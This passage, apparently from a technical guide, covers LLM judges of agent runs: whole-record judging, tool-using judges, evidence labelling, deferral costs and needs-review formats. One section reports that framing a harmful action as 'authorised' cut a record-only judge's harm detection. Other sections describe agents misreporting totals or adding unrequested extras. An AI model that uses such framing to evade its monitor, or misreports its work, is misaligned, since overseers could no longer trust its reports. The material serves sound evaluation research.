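Newer models may have less trouble with long records. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whole runs by desktop agents, each in a single request with up to hundreds of screenshots. The 305 tasks averaged 9.2 subgoals, which the agent had to complete in order. For every step, the judge named the subgoal the agent was working on and decided whether that subgoal was feasible and whether the step advanced or completed it.

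The judge's verdict on whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human label for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second person labelling independently. The judge was much worse than people at recognising subgoals that were impossible in the environment, with a macro F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.92. One difficulty is that a missing menu option looks the same as one the agent hasn't found yet.

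GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 82 cents per run at its highest reasoning setting. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human label for 91.2% of subgoals at about 5 cents per run. Requests of this size worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors.

These results suggest that a strong judge often doesn't need an excerpt. They don't show that the whole record works better than a good selection, because *OSWorld-Pro* doesn't compare the two for these models. Selection is still necessary for a judge that can't accept the whole record.

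### Judges that fetch evidence

No way of selecting from the record can supply a fact that was never in it. Some judges therefore use tools to look for more evidence before they decide. You and colleagues call this approach Agent-as-a-Judge and describe it as a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is the information the judge has at step t, starting with the item and its context. The judge's policy π picks a check aₜ, such as a database query. Running the check (Ω) returns the result oₜ, and the update u adds it to the judge's information. After the last check, at step T, the judge gives its verdict ŷ.

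For the invented booking, such a judge could query the database for extras itself, so nobody would need to put the entry into its evidence package. It could also repeat the search for the 14 missing fares, but prices may have changed since the booking, so it might still be unable to decide C5.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help judges in *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark of 516 agent runs on 155 tasks involving web searches, files and databases, and office software. For all tasks except the web searches, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state and let the judge inspect it. They scored judges by F1, which combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of good work that the judge passes.

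With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. A judge that passed every run would score 67 on a set of half good and half bad runs, so both models still make many errors with tools. GPT-5 mini gained most on presentations, from 45.1 to 76.3, and least on databases, from 65.5 to 67.3.

A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools, as Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. Shi and colleagues tested only two models with tools because of budget limits. DeepSeek scored higher when allowed more rounds of tool use, with the largest gains when the limit was low. More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at the medium reasoning setting and 73.8 at the high one.

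You et al. also found uneven gains when comparing five such judges on three benchmarks that mainly measure preferences. Fetching evidence should help most when the judgment depends on something outside the text, and a preference between two written answers often doesn't.

### VeriCUA's checks and their cost

VeriCUA inspects the environment before it writes a rubric. If the task is to save a note, for example, it looks for the app's files and databases so its later checks look in the right place. It then chooses screen-based or code-based checks for each requirement, and stops when it has settled the essential requirements or used up its budget. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict of success, failure or abstention.

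Sun and colleagues compared it with two other judges on the live state that agents left. One judge made a single call with the task and the final screenshot. The other wrote a checking script without first inspecting the app. All three used Gemini 3 Flash, and each benchmark's own code supplied the reference labels.

| Environment | Accuracy: single call | Accuracy: script | Accuracy: VeriCUA | False passes: single call | False passes: script | False passes: VeriCUA |
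|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| Desktop apps | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Scientific software | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

These figures count VeriCUA's abstentions as fails, and its coverage was between 70% and 82%. Some of its apparent errors were actually errors in the reference labels. In the desktop environment, the benchmark's code had wrongly failed the agent in about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes.

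Much of the gain came from reading stored data. On the phone tasks, VeriCUA decided 45% of cases when it could inspect only the screen and 82% when it could also use code. It made three false passes in each setting. In one case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Both other judges passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage.

The advantage was smaller on recordings, where VeriCUA could examine only the saved screens and logs. On 1,019 human-labelled recordings, VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the 284 hardest, VeriCUA was 70.4% accurate and the single call 57.0%. A single call to Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hardest cases.

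VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens for each of these recordings, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. Live checks used fewer tokens, about 39,000 per run, and took 97 seconds, while the script used 16,000 tokens and took 60 seconds. For ordinary recordings, a single call to a stronger model therefore looks like the better choice. VeriCUA's exploration is easier to justify when it can read live state.

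### Inspecting the state with and without the record

A judge that can inspect the final state may not need the record as well. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested this on harm done by agents, such as stealing data or destroying files. One judge read only the record, another could only inspect the final state with read-only tools, and a third could do both. The judge models were DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, and the figures for OS-Harm, a set of 150 human-labelled runs, come from the DeepSeek judge.

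| Share of harmful runs detected | Record only | State only | One judge with both | Either of the first two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and shell | 68% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Browser | 23% | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| OS-Harm | 67% | 64% | 69% | 77% |

The first two judges missed different things. In one browser case, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The record showed only that the agent had written a card, while the state showed that the user's card was gone. But when an agent obeyed a malicious instruction without changing anything, the state held no trace of it. The state-only judge also couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

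Setia and colleagues recommend running two separate judges and returning a harm verdict if either detects harm. On OS-Harm, this produced false alarms on 15 of the 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the record-only judge. The state-only judge also gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs, so its 95% figure for browser runs covers only the cases it decided.

They argue against a single judge with both sources mainly because of how it behaved. On the OS-Harm runs, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls, compared with 24.1 for the state-only judge, and in one case it missed harm that the state-only judge found. But it may not have needed some of the extra calls because the record already contained the answer, and it detected slightly more harm on OS-Harm than the state-only judge did. Two judges do seem to detect more harm than one, though the difference was only one or two cases in the first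 two environments.

With GPT-4.1, the state-only judge cost 51 cents per run, compared with 27 cents for the judge with both sources. Setia and colleagues suggest running the expensive version once on a set of tasks, then writing cheap code checks for the harms it finds.

The judge also needs both sources to detect the invented booking. A designer could have the judge check the database before it reads the agent's account, so that the account can't make it less likely to check. Setia and colleagues didn't test this order.

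### Ranking observations above the agent's claims

A record mixes what happened with what the agent said about it. VeriCUA labels each piece of evidence as **attested** if it shows the state of the task, or **asserted** if it shows only what the agent intended or claimed. A database query or a screenshot taken after an action is attested. The agent's completion message is asserted, and so is a screenshot taken before the action, because it can show only what the agent was about to do.

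Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't satisfy a requirement on its own. In a live environment, VeriCUA needs at least one attested reading of stored data to mark a requirement as met, and two separate checks to mark it as unmet. The software that runs each check labels the evidence, so the judge model can't relabel a claim as an observation. It also rejects any finding that cites a check the judge never ran.

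A designer can label the evidence for an ordinary judge in the same way. In the invented booking, the labels might be:

| Source | Label | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry read after the run | Observation | Date, fare conditions, total and extras |
| Saved search results | Observation, incomplete | 20 of the available fares |
| User's messages | Request | What the user wanted and agreed to |
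| Agent's booking call | Attempt | What the agent tried to book |
| Agent's final reply | Claim | What the agent told the user |

The judge still needs the reply for C6, but only as the statement to check.

The Universal Verifier has rules for comparing claims with observations. A **contradicted** claim conflicts with the evidence, as when an agent reports that a site has no booking system but a screenshot shows a booking calendar. A **fabricated** claim has no basis in the evidence, such as a price that appears on none of the screens. Both kinds of claim fail, but a **supported** claim passes even if the agent didn't explain it. For example, an agent that looked through all the relevant pages and found no booking form may report that online booking isn't available.

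That last rule requires the agent to have looked everywhere it should. One task asked for the highest-ranked hockey team in a conference with two divisions, and the agent checked only one. The Universal Verifier treats this as an omission and fails the agent.

In the invented booking, the database entry contradicts "€231 in total", while "refundable" is supported. A promise of free date changes would be fabricated if no fare condition mentioned them. Calling the fare the cheapest would be an omission if the agent had viewed only 20 of the 34 fares. But only the saved file is known to be incomplete, and the agent may have seen all 34.

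### Extracting the evidence before judging

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates observation from judgment. The judge first lists the text and visual details in the screenshots. It then matches this list to the agent's claims and to facts that people had said the agent must check. Finally, it decides whether the evidence supports the answer.

When Qwen3-VL-235B judged from the extracted evidence, its agreement with people was between 89% and 97%, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58% to 72% when it judged from the images. The gap was large even for runs of 17 steps or fewer, so the length of the record can't be the only reason extraction helped.

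Extraction can also lose evidence. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted list left out the visual details, and later steps could not recover them. Keeping a link from each item to its screenshot would let a judge or a person check the original.

The method also exposed answers that looked right but lacked support. Gemini's web agent appeared to complete 83.2% of EVIDENT's 220 tasks, but it had seen the required evidence and made only claims that the evidence supported in just 48.6% of the 220. In another 12.7% it had never seen the required evidence, and in 21.8% it had seen the evidence but claimed more than it supported. Nam and colleagues had three people review the 27 Gemini runs that the judge had classified as missing required evidence, and all three agreed that it was missing in 25.

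Under this standard, a correct answer fails if the agent didn't verify it. That makes sense for prices and availability, which change, but it may be too strict when common knowledge would be enough.

### Does the agent's own account sway the judge?

The agent writes part of the record the judge relies on, so a persuasive account could hide a bad action. Setia and colleagues tested this on two harmful tasks, with three runs at each of five levels of narration. The agent's command and its effect stayed the same, and only the requested commentary and the framing of the task changed.

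The record-only judge detected the harm in 4 of 6 runs when the task asked for no commentary, and in 4 of 6 when it asked the agent to confirm that it had followed instructions. When the task also began by stating that the action was authorised, the judge detected the harm in only 1 of 6 runs. The state-only judge detected it in all 6 runs in every condition.

The drop from 4 to 1 could be due to chance (p = 0.24). It also followed a change in the task's framing, and more commentary from the agent had no clear effect. In the two environments that Setia and colleagues built their tests on, the judge's explanations for 27 of its 31 misses mentioned authorisation, instructions or routine work. This also suggests that framing mattered, though such explanations are weak evidence.

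The experiment didn't test whether showing a judge the agent's private reasoning changes its verdict. Sun and colleagues' comparison of judges on recordings doesn't settle this either. Only one of the three simpler judges saw the agent's thoughts, and it also saw fewer screenshots than the others. It had the lowest accuracy on the hard cases but the highest balanced accuracy.

None of the six booking criteria depends on the agent's reasoning, so it is safer to leave it out of the judge calls for them. A criterion about intent, such as whether the agent knowingly ignored a rule, might need the reasoning, which should then be labelled as the agent's claim. The judge must always treat text inside the record as evidence, never as instructions.

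## Why forced verdicts cause errors and when deferral pays

Some questions can't be settled even when the judge has a clear rubric and all the saved evidence. In the invented booking, the judge must decide for C5 whether a cheaper refundable fare was on sale, but the saved file contains only 20 of the 34 fares. A judge that can only answer pass or fail still has to choose one.

### How a guess becomes a verdict

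If the file lists the fares in no particular order and most of them are refundable, the cheapest refundable fare is about equally likely to be in any of the 34 positions. The chance that it is among the 20 saved fares is therefore about 59% (20/34). On this evidence, a judge will be wrong about 41% of the time if it passes C5 and about 59% of the time if it fails it.

Missing evidence makes a case undecidable only if it could change the verdict. If the search tool had sorted the fares by price, lowest first, the fourteen missing fares would all cost at least as much as those in the file, and the judge could safely pass C5.

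The output doesn't show the 59%. The judge returns the same "pass" on C5 as on C1, where it read the date in the database. Its written reason may not show the difference either, because "€231 is the lowest refundable fare in the search results" is true of the saved file and could be mistaken for proof.

These guesses also don't average out over many cases. If the file is truncated in 30 of 100 bookings and the judge passes all 30, the pass rate on C5 is the same whether all 30 agents found the cheapest fare or none did. The reported rate could be up to 30 points too high, and grading more bookings wouldn't correct it.

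Judges' errors often lean in one direction. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, had 14 language models assess feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty Python programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Other judges lean towards false fails, as WebVoyager did with GPT-5.2 on the 140 web-agent runs. Neither experiment measured guesses separately, but a judge with a strong lean probably guesses in that direction too.

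### Four causes and their remedies

A judge may be unable to decide a case for four different reasons, and what helps with one may be useless for another.

| Cause | Invented example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The file has 20 of the 34 fares | Fetch the other 14 |
| Conflicting evidence | The database marks the fare as refundable, but the airline's confirmation describes it as non-refundable | Report both statements and their sources |
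| Ambiguous criterion | The airline refunds only in vouchers, and C2 has no rule about vouchers | Rewrite the criterion |
| Question beyond the judge's competence | The refund depends on a clause that takes legal training to interpret | Ask an expert |

When evidence is missing, the designer first has to decide where it should have come from. If the logging software cut off the list of fares, the judge should defer. If the agent skipped a search that the rubric requires, the judge can fail the agent for the omission.

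Evidence conflicts when two observations of equal standing disagree. The agent's "€231" and the database's €249 don't conflict in this sense, because the agent's figure is only a claim and the database's is an observation, which outranks it. But if the database and the airline's confirmation disagree about the refund, the judge has no good reason to prefer either. Reporting the conflict lets the developer find out which system is wrong. If the judge were forced to give a verdict on C2, the developer would see only a grade for the agent and miss the fault in the booking system.

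Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) divide unclear criteria into ambiguous and vague ones in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*. An ambiguous instruction allows more than one interpretation. In their example, raters decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may recognise an old slur. A vague instruction doesn't show where to draw the line, as with "The fare is reasonably cheap". They suggest adding context to ambiguous items and refining the definitions in vague ones.

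Sending an unclear criterion to a reviewer settles only one case, because the next reviewer may choose the other reading, as the human examiners did with the contested answer from Thailand's bar exam. A rule about vouchers applies to every later case.

A question is beyond the judge's competence if the evidence is complete and the criterion is clear, but the judge lacks the knowledge to apply the criterion to the evidence. A stronger judge model helps most with these questions, but it can't supply fourteen missing fares or determine which reading of "refundable" the designer intended.

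When a case has several causes, the criterion should be settled first. Until someone decides whether a voucher counts as a refund, nobody can tell which of the 34 fares matter for C5.

Research on deferral is much older than LLM judges. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to make a prediction and distinguishes two reasons for declining. In **ambiguity rejection**, the model can't recover the right answer from the input, for example because the input lacks an important feature, and more training data may not help. The missing fares resemble this type. In **novelty rejection**, the input is too different from the training examples, as an unfamiliar legal clause might be. Neither type fits an ambiguous criterion very well, presumably because most of these models learn their categories from labelled examples instead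 of reading a rule.

The survey also describes three places where a system can decide to decline. A separate filter can check the input before the model runs, a second component can inspect the model's output, or the model can have "decline" as one of its possible answers. For C5, a filter is the simplest choice. A few lines of code can compare the number of saved fares with the total that the search tool reported and send the case to a person without calling the judge, which also makes the reason for the deferral obvious. But a filter can't detect when a complete case is hard for the judge, so it doesn't replace the other two.

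### What a forced choice hides

Ambiguous criteria also distort the human labels that developers use to check their judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares **forced choice**, where the rater picks one option, with **response sets**, where the rater marks every reasonable option. If the options are "yes" and "no", the response set can be only yes, only no, or both.

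Two hypothetical cases show what information a forced choice loses. In each, ten reviewers decide whether a booking meets a criterion, and those who find both verdicts reasonable split evenly when they have to choose.

| Number of reviewers (invented) | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "pass" reasonable | 7 | 4 |
| Find only "fail" reasonable | 3 | 0 |
| Find both reasonable | 0 | 6 |
| Choose "pass" when forced | 7 | 7 |
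| Choose "fail" when forced | 3 | 3 |

Both cases get the same votes, but three reviewers consider a pass wrong in case A and none do in case B. If a judge passes case B, three of the ten votes count against it even though no reviewer thinks it made a mistake.

The votes follow from the response sets:

share voting pass = share with only "pass" + f × share with both

Here f is the share of undecided raters who choose "pass" when forced, which is 0.5 in this example. For case B, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Guerdan and colleagues replace f with a matrix so that the formula works for any number of options, and add a second matrix to account for raters' mistakes. The calculation can't be reversed without more information, because many different response sets produce the same votes.

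A judge model has its own f. It may find the same verdicts reasonable as people do but seem to disagree with them because it picks a different one when forced to choose. Another judge may make the same forced choices as people even though it finds different verdicts reasonable.

To measure this, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or factually consistent with its source. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all far weaker than the judges of late 2026. Each model rated every item repeatedly in both formats. On the fluency task, a model that had picked the negative option when forced would also accept the positive one an estimated 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

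These differences can change which judge a developer picks. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one measure of agreement with people's forced choices. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent, and picking GPT-3.5 Turbo instead increased the bias by 28 percentage points. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge did best on both agreement and bias. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers nine models and reports that judges picked by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

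The human response sets in these experiments were simulated because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers assumed various rates at which people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and the size of the effect depends on the assumed rate. Up to about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure was nearly as good as response sets. It is therefore worth measuring how often real reviewers of agent runs find both verdicts reasonable before changing the whole labelling process.

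With both kinds of rating on only 100 items, the researchers could estimate how the two formats relate and pick judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Their first recommendation is simpler, which is for the designer to add a "maybe" option and define it as the answer whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

That "maybe" means both verdicts are defensible even with all the evidence. On C5, the €231 fare either was or wasn't the cheapest, so only one verdict is correct, but the judge outputs needs-review because it lacks the evidence to tell which. If one option covers both situations, the developer can't tell whether to rewrite the criterion or look for the missing fares.

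### Chow's rule

Deferral costs money, so a judge shouldn't defer every case it has some doubt about. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when to defer for machines that read printed characters on business documents such as cheques. He assigned a loss to rejecting a character and a separate loss to each kind of error, since reading a 4 as a 9 may do more harm than reading it as an asterisk. The best machine makes whichever decision has the lowest expected loss. Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints this paper and Chow's second paper on the subject, from 1970.

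For a judge with two verdicts, let p be the probability that the work is good, given the evidence. Assume for now that a reviewer is always right. The expected costs are:

- pass: (1 − p) × cost of a false pass
- fail: p × cost of a false fail
- needs review: cost of a review

Deferring is cheaper than failing the work if p is greater than the review cost divided by the false-fail cost. It is cheaper than passing the work if 1 − p is greater than the review cost divided by the false-pass cost. Together, these conditions give the range in which the judge should defer:

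review cost / false-fail cost < p < 1 − (review cost / false-pass cost)

Suppose a review costs 1, a false fail costs 4 because a developer looks for a fault that doesn't exist, and a false pass costs 10 because a faulty agent reaches customers. If p is the probability that the work is good, the judge should defer when 1/4 < p < 1 − 1/10, or between 0.25 and 0.90. It should therefore be at least 90% sure that work is good before passing it, but only 75% sure that work is bad before failing it.

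For C5, p is about 0.59, well inside the range. The expected loss is 0.41 × 10 = 4.1 for passing it, 0.59 × 4 = 2.4 for failing it, and 1 for sending it to review. Without the option to defer, failing C5 would have the lowest expected loss, even though the agent probably did find the cheapest fare.

The judge only needs to know which side of each threshold p is on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point for the simpler case in which both errors carry the same penalty. If the penalty for a review is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, the model should predict the positive class whenever p is above 0.8, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But an estimate on the wrong side of a threshold leads to the wrong decision, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues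 in which Chow's rule performed poorly with badly estimated probabilities.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which narrows the range. If they are wrong 10% of the time on both good and bad work, and the other costs are the same as before, the cost of deferring becomes 1 + 0.1 × [4p + 10(1 − p)], or 2 − 0.6p. The judge should then defer only when p is between about 0.43 and 0.85.

### A batch of 1,000 cases

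In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 cases, 800 are clear and 200 are unclear. The judge is right on 97% of the clear cases and 60% of the unclear ones, while human reviewers are right on 90% of the cases they receive. If the judge decides every case, it makes 104 errors: 800 × 0.03 = 24 on the clear cases and 200 × 0.40 = 80 on the unclear ones.

| Cases sent to reviewers (invented) | Reviews | Judge's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
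|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 104 | 0 | 104 |
| All 200 unclear cases | 200 | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| 120 unclear and 40 clear cases | 160 | 55 | 16 | 71 |
| 160 cases picked at random | 160 | 87 | 16 | 103 |

The second row assumes that the judge identifies every unclear case. The third is more realistic, because the judge misses 80 unclear cases and defers 40 that it could have decided. Even so, deferral removes about a third of the errors. The benefit depends on which cases the judge defers. Deferring cases at random adds the cost of human review but removes almost no errors, because the judge's average accuracy of 89.6% is about the same as the reviewers' 90%.

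Deferring the 40 clear cases adds about three errors, because the reviewers make four and the judge would have made about one. In practice, reviewers would probably be more than 90% accurate on easy cases, so the increase may be smaller.

Sending all 200 unclear cases in the batch to human review prevents 60 errors, or one for every 3.3 reviews, so the reviews are worthwhile if the average prevented error costs more than 3.3 reviews. With the costs used above, that holds even if all the prevented errors are false fails. The more realistic policy takes 4.8 reviews to prevent one error. That is more than the cost of a false fail, so the policy is worthwhile only if enough of the prevented errors are false passes.

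Chow's 1970 paper points out that rejection withholds correct decisions along with errors, so some reviews always go to cases the judge would have got right. With two possible verdicts, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so a deferral can remove at most half an error on average, even if the reviewer is perfect. A judge that defers its least certain cases first benefits most from the first reviews and less from each later one.

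*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured this trade-off on pairs of summaries, with the majority preference of human raters as the correct answer. The target was 90% agreement with that majority. When GPT-4-turbo judged every pair, it missed the target in all 1,000 random splits of the data. A chain of three judges, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4-turbo, passed a pair to the next judge if the current one wasn't confident enough. The chain reached the target in 90.8% of the splits but decided only 55.7% of the pairs, which would leave the other 44.3% for people to judge. These judges are old, and stronger ones would presumably defer less to reach the same target.

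### When deferral does not pay

If a review costs too much, Chow's rule no longer has a range of probabilities in which to defer. With error costs of 4 and 10, the range disappears once a review costs 4 × 10 / (4 + 10), or about 2.9. With equal error costs, the limit is half the cost of an error, as Chow found in 1970. Reviews may not be worthwhile for a developer comparing early prototypes, because a wrong verdict on one run does little harm. They may be well worthwhile when the same developer is deciding whether to release an agent.

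Deferral also fails if the reviewer has no more evidence than the judge. A person who receives the same truncated file has the same 59% chance of being right about C5. The review helps only if that person can get the missing fares, for example from the search tool's own logs. If nobody kept the fares, C5 will stay undecided for this booking, and the money is better spent on fixing the logging software.

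Sometimes human review wouldn't change the overall result. If C4 is a must-pass criterion, the invented booking already fails because of the €18 seat, so a review of C5 could change only the weighted score. Developers can skip that review if they need only the overall result, but not if they want to know how well the agent searches for fares.

Repeated deferrals for the same reason are usually a poor use of reviewers' time. If 60 of the 200 unclear cases in the batch involve refunds in vouchers, adding one borderline rule to C2 takes less work than 60 reviews and prevents the same deferrals in every later batch.

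## Wording the needs-review option and how judges use it

Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown", but the judge also needs instructions on when to do so. In Autorubric, this option is called CANNOT_ASSESS. The standard prompt by Rao and Callison-Burch marks it "use rarely" and gives missing attachments and garbled text as examples of when it applies. The prompt forbids this verdict when the judge can make a reasonable inference or when the work doesn't meet the criterion.

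With that wording, a judge could still guess on C5 in the invented booking, because it might treat the 20 saved fares as enough for a reasonable inference. "Use rarely" doesn't help much, since a judge that decides one criterion per call has no record of how often it deferred on the other criteria. And if the judge answers "Unknown", the reviewer still has to work out what is missing.

### An output format for the booking

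A more useful format makes the judge cite the evidence on both sides before it gives a verdict. For the invented booking, the completed output would be:

| Criterion | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: route and date | User's second message: 13 May. Database entry: Lisbon to Berlin, 13 May | None | Pass |
| C2: refundable fare | Database entry: refundable | None | Pass |
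| C3: total under €250 | Database entry: €231 + €18 = €249 | None | Pass |
| C4: no unrequested extras | None | Database entry: seat charge of €18. User's first message: no extras | Fail |
| C5: no cheaper refundable fare | Search results: €231 is the lowest refundable fare of the 20 saved | None | Needs review |
| C6: truthful final reply | Reply and database entry: refundable | Reply: €231 in total. Database entry: €249 | Fail |

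A deferred criterion has two more fields. For C5 they would be:

- **Reason:** missing evidence. The file lacks 14 of the 34 fares, and any of them could be refundable and cheaper.
- **What would settle it:** the full list of fares at the time of booking, for example from the search tool's own log.

The reason starts with a fixed label for one of the four causes: missing evidence, conflicting evidence, unclear criterion, or beyond the judge's competence. The developer can then count how often each cause occurs.

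### "Not met", "not shown" and "conflicting"

A criterion is not met if the evidence shows that the agent failed it, and not shown if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The evidence is conflicting if two observations of equal standing disagree. Without separate labels for these cases, a judge has to mark some of them as a pass or a fail, and the wording of the criterion may determine which. Suppose the database entry is missing and the judge rightly ignores the agent's claims. The judge sees no sign of a refundable fare, so C2 looks like a fail, and no sign of an extra, so C4 looks like a pass, but neither verdict is based on evidence about the booking.

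A criterion that doesn't apply needs its own label, because a person would have nothing to review. In CHARM-100, Rao and Callison-Burch's set of chatbot conversations, the criterion on specific advice has a "not applicable" option for questions that don't call for any, such as requests for a definition.

LLM judges given one label for undecided claims don't necessarily use it for every kind of undecided claim. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini check claims by majority vote. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence that human annotators gathered. When the permitted labels were "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", the panel answered "supported" or "refuted" on 88.7% of the 150 claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting. With a fourth label for conflicting evidence and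 detailed instructions for using it, the share fell to 18.7%. If a needs-review option mentions only missing evidence, judges would probably also fail to use it for many claims with conflicting evidence.

The instructions should also state when the judge may not defer. For the invented booking, they could read:

- Pass or fail the criterion if the available evidence settles it, even if other evidence is missing.
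- Answer "needs review" if a missing fact could change the verdict, and name the fact.
- Answer "needs review" if two observations disagree, and cite both. If the agent's claim disagrees with an observation, go by the observation.
- Don't defer because a case is close. Apply the borderline rule, and defer only if no rule covers the case.
- If the criterion required the agent to provide something and the agent didn't, fail it.

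Nobody has tested this exact wording, and the experiments below suggest that even careful instructions work only partly.

### Cherry-pick Override

Xu calls it **Cherry-pick Override** when a judge has evidence on both sides and is allowed to answer "conflicting", but returns "supported" or "refuted". In one example, the claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted", with an average stated confidence of 0.96.

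Four newer judges, tested individually with the same prompt, made the error more often than the panel. The table also shows how often each judge gave a definite verdict on 35 claims labelled as lacking evidence, and how often it wrongly answered "conflicting" on about 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way.

| Judge | One-sided verdict on conflicting evidence | Definite verdict on insufficient evidence | False "conflicting" on one-sided evidence |
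|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17.1% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 5.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 4.0% |

The judges that missed the fewest conflicts also reported the most false ones. Some of the difference between judges is therefore probably due to how readily they answer "conflicting" rather than how well they recognise conflicts.

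Every judge received the annotators' evidence, so search failures can't explain the missed conflicts. Fetching more evidence may help when a judge decides too early, but it won't help a judge that ignores one side of the evidence it already has.

To find out whether the judges had detected the conflicts, Xu asked them again in a fresh context, giving them the claim and the evidence but not the earlier verdict or the four labels. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required an exact quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where a one-sided verdict had been correct, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases, respectively.

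These two judges could therefore recognise about two thirds of the conflicts they had missed. That doesn't prove they had recognised the conflicts while deciding, because the new question directed their attention to the two sides. The test was uninformative for the other two judges, which reported a conflict in only 56% and 54% of the cases where their own verdict had been "conflicting". Xu had set 70% in advance as the minimum for a valid test.

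A majority vote can also hide a conflict that one judge found. In 13 of 27 one-sided panel verdicts with complete votes, two judges outvoted a third that declined to take a side. A rule that returned "conflicting" whenever any judge did cut the panel's one-sided verdicts from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

The exact rates are uncertain, mainly because people also disagree about what counts as a conflict. When two reviewers labelled 20 of the claims under one written rubric, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with none in common. Some of the judges' one-sided verdicts may therefore be defensible. The hosting service also mattered, as gpt-oss-120b gave different verdicts on 22% of the claims when two services ran it with the same prompt.

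The judges also ranked differently on a second set, which paired supporting and refuting sentences from Wikipedia. gpt-oss-120b had the lowest rate of one-sided verdicts, at 24%, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest, at 38%. But many of those sentences came from before and after an edit, so the newer sentence may have been right in some cases.

### Deciding without the relevant evidence

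*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges use "not enough information" by removing evidence. Judges first received 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with its annotated evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. They then received the same claims with only the unrelated passages, so they would normally be expected not to decide.

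Two small open-weight models still gave definite verdicts, Qwen 3.5 9B on 43 claims (14%) and Qwen 3.5 27B on 21 (7%). Their verdicts matched the reference label in 27 of the 43 cases and 17 of the 21, so they weren't all guesses. The researchers had chosen passages on similar topics, some of which may have been relevant, and the models may have learned some answers in training. A developer should still treat such verdicts as unsupported, because a model can't learn from training whether a particular booking includes a seat charge.

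Judges seem worse at recognising that evidence is missing when they have other material on the same subject. A companion study by the same group, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), used Qwen 3.5 9B to judge 293 claims, including 65 Wikipedia-based ones labelled "not enough information". For 39 of the 65, the judge's small collection of passages held nothing on the subject, and it got one wrong. For the other 26, the collection held evidence for a related claim, and the judge got 15 wrong.

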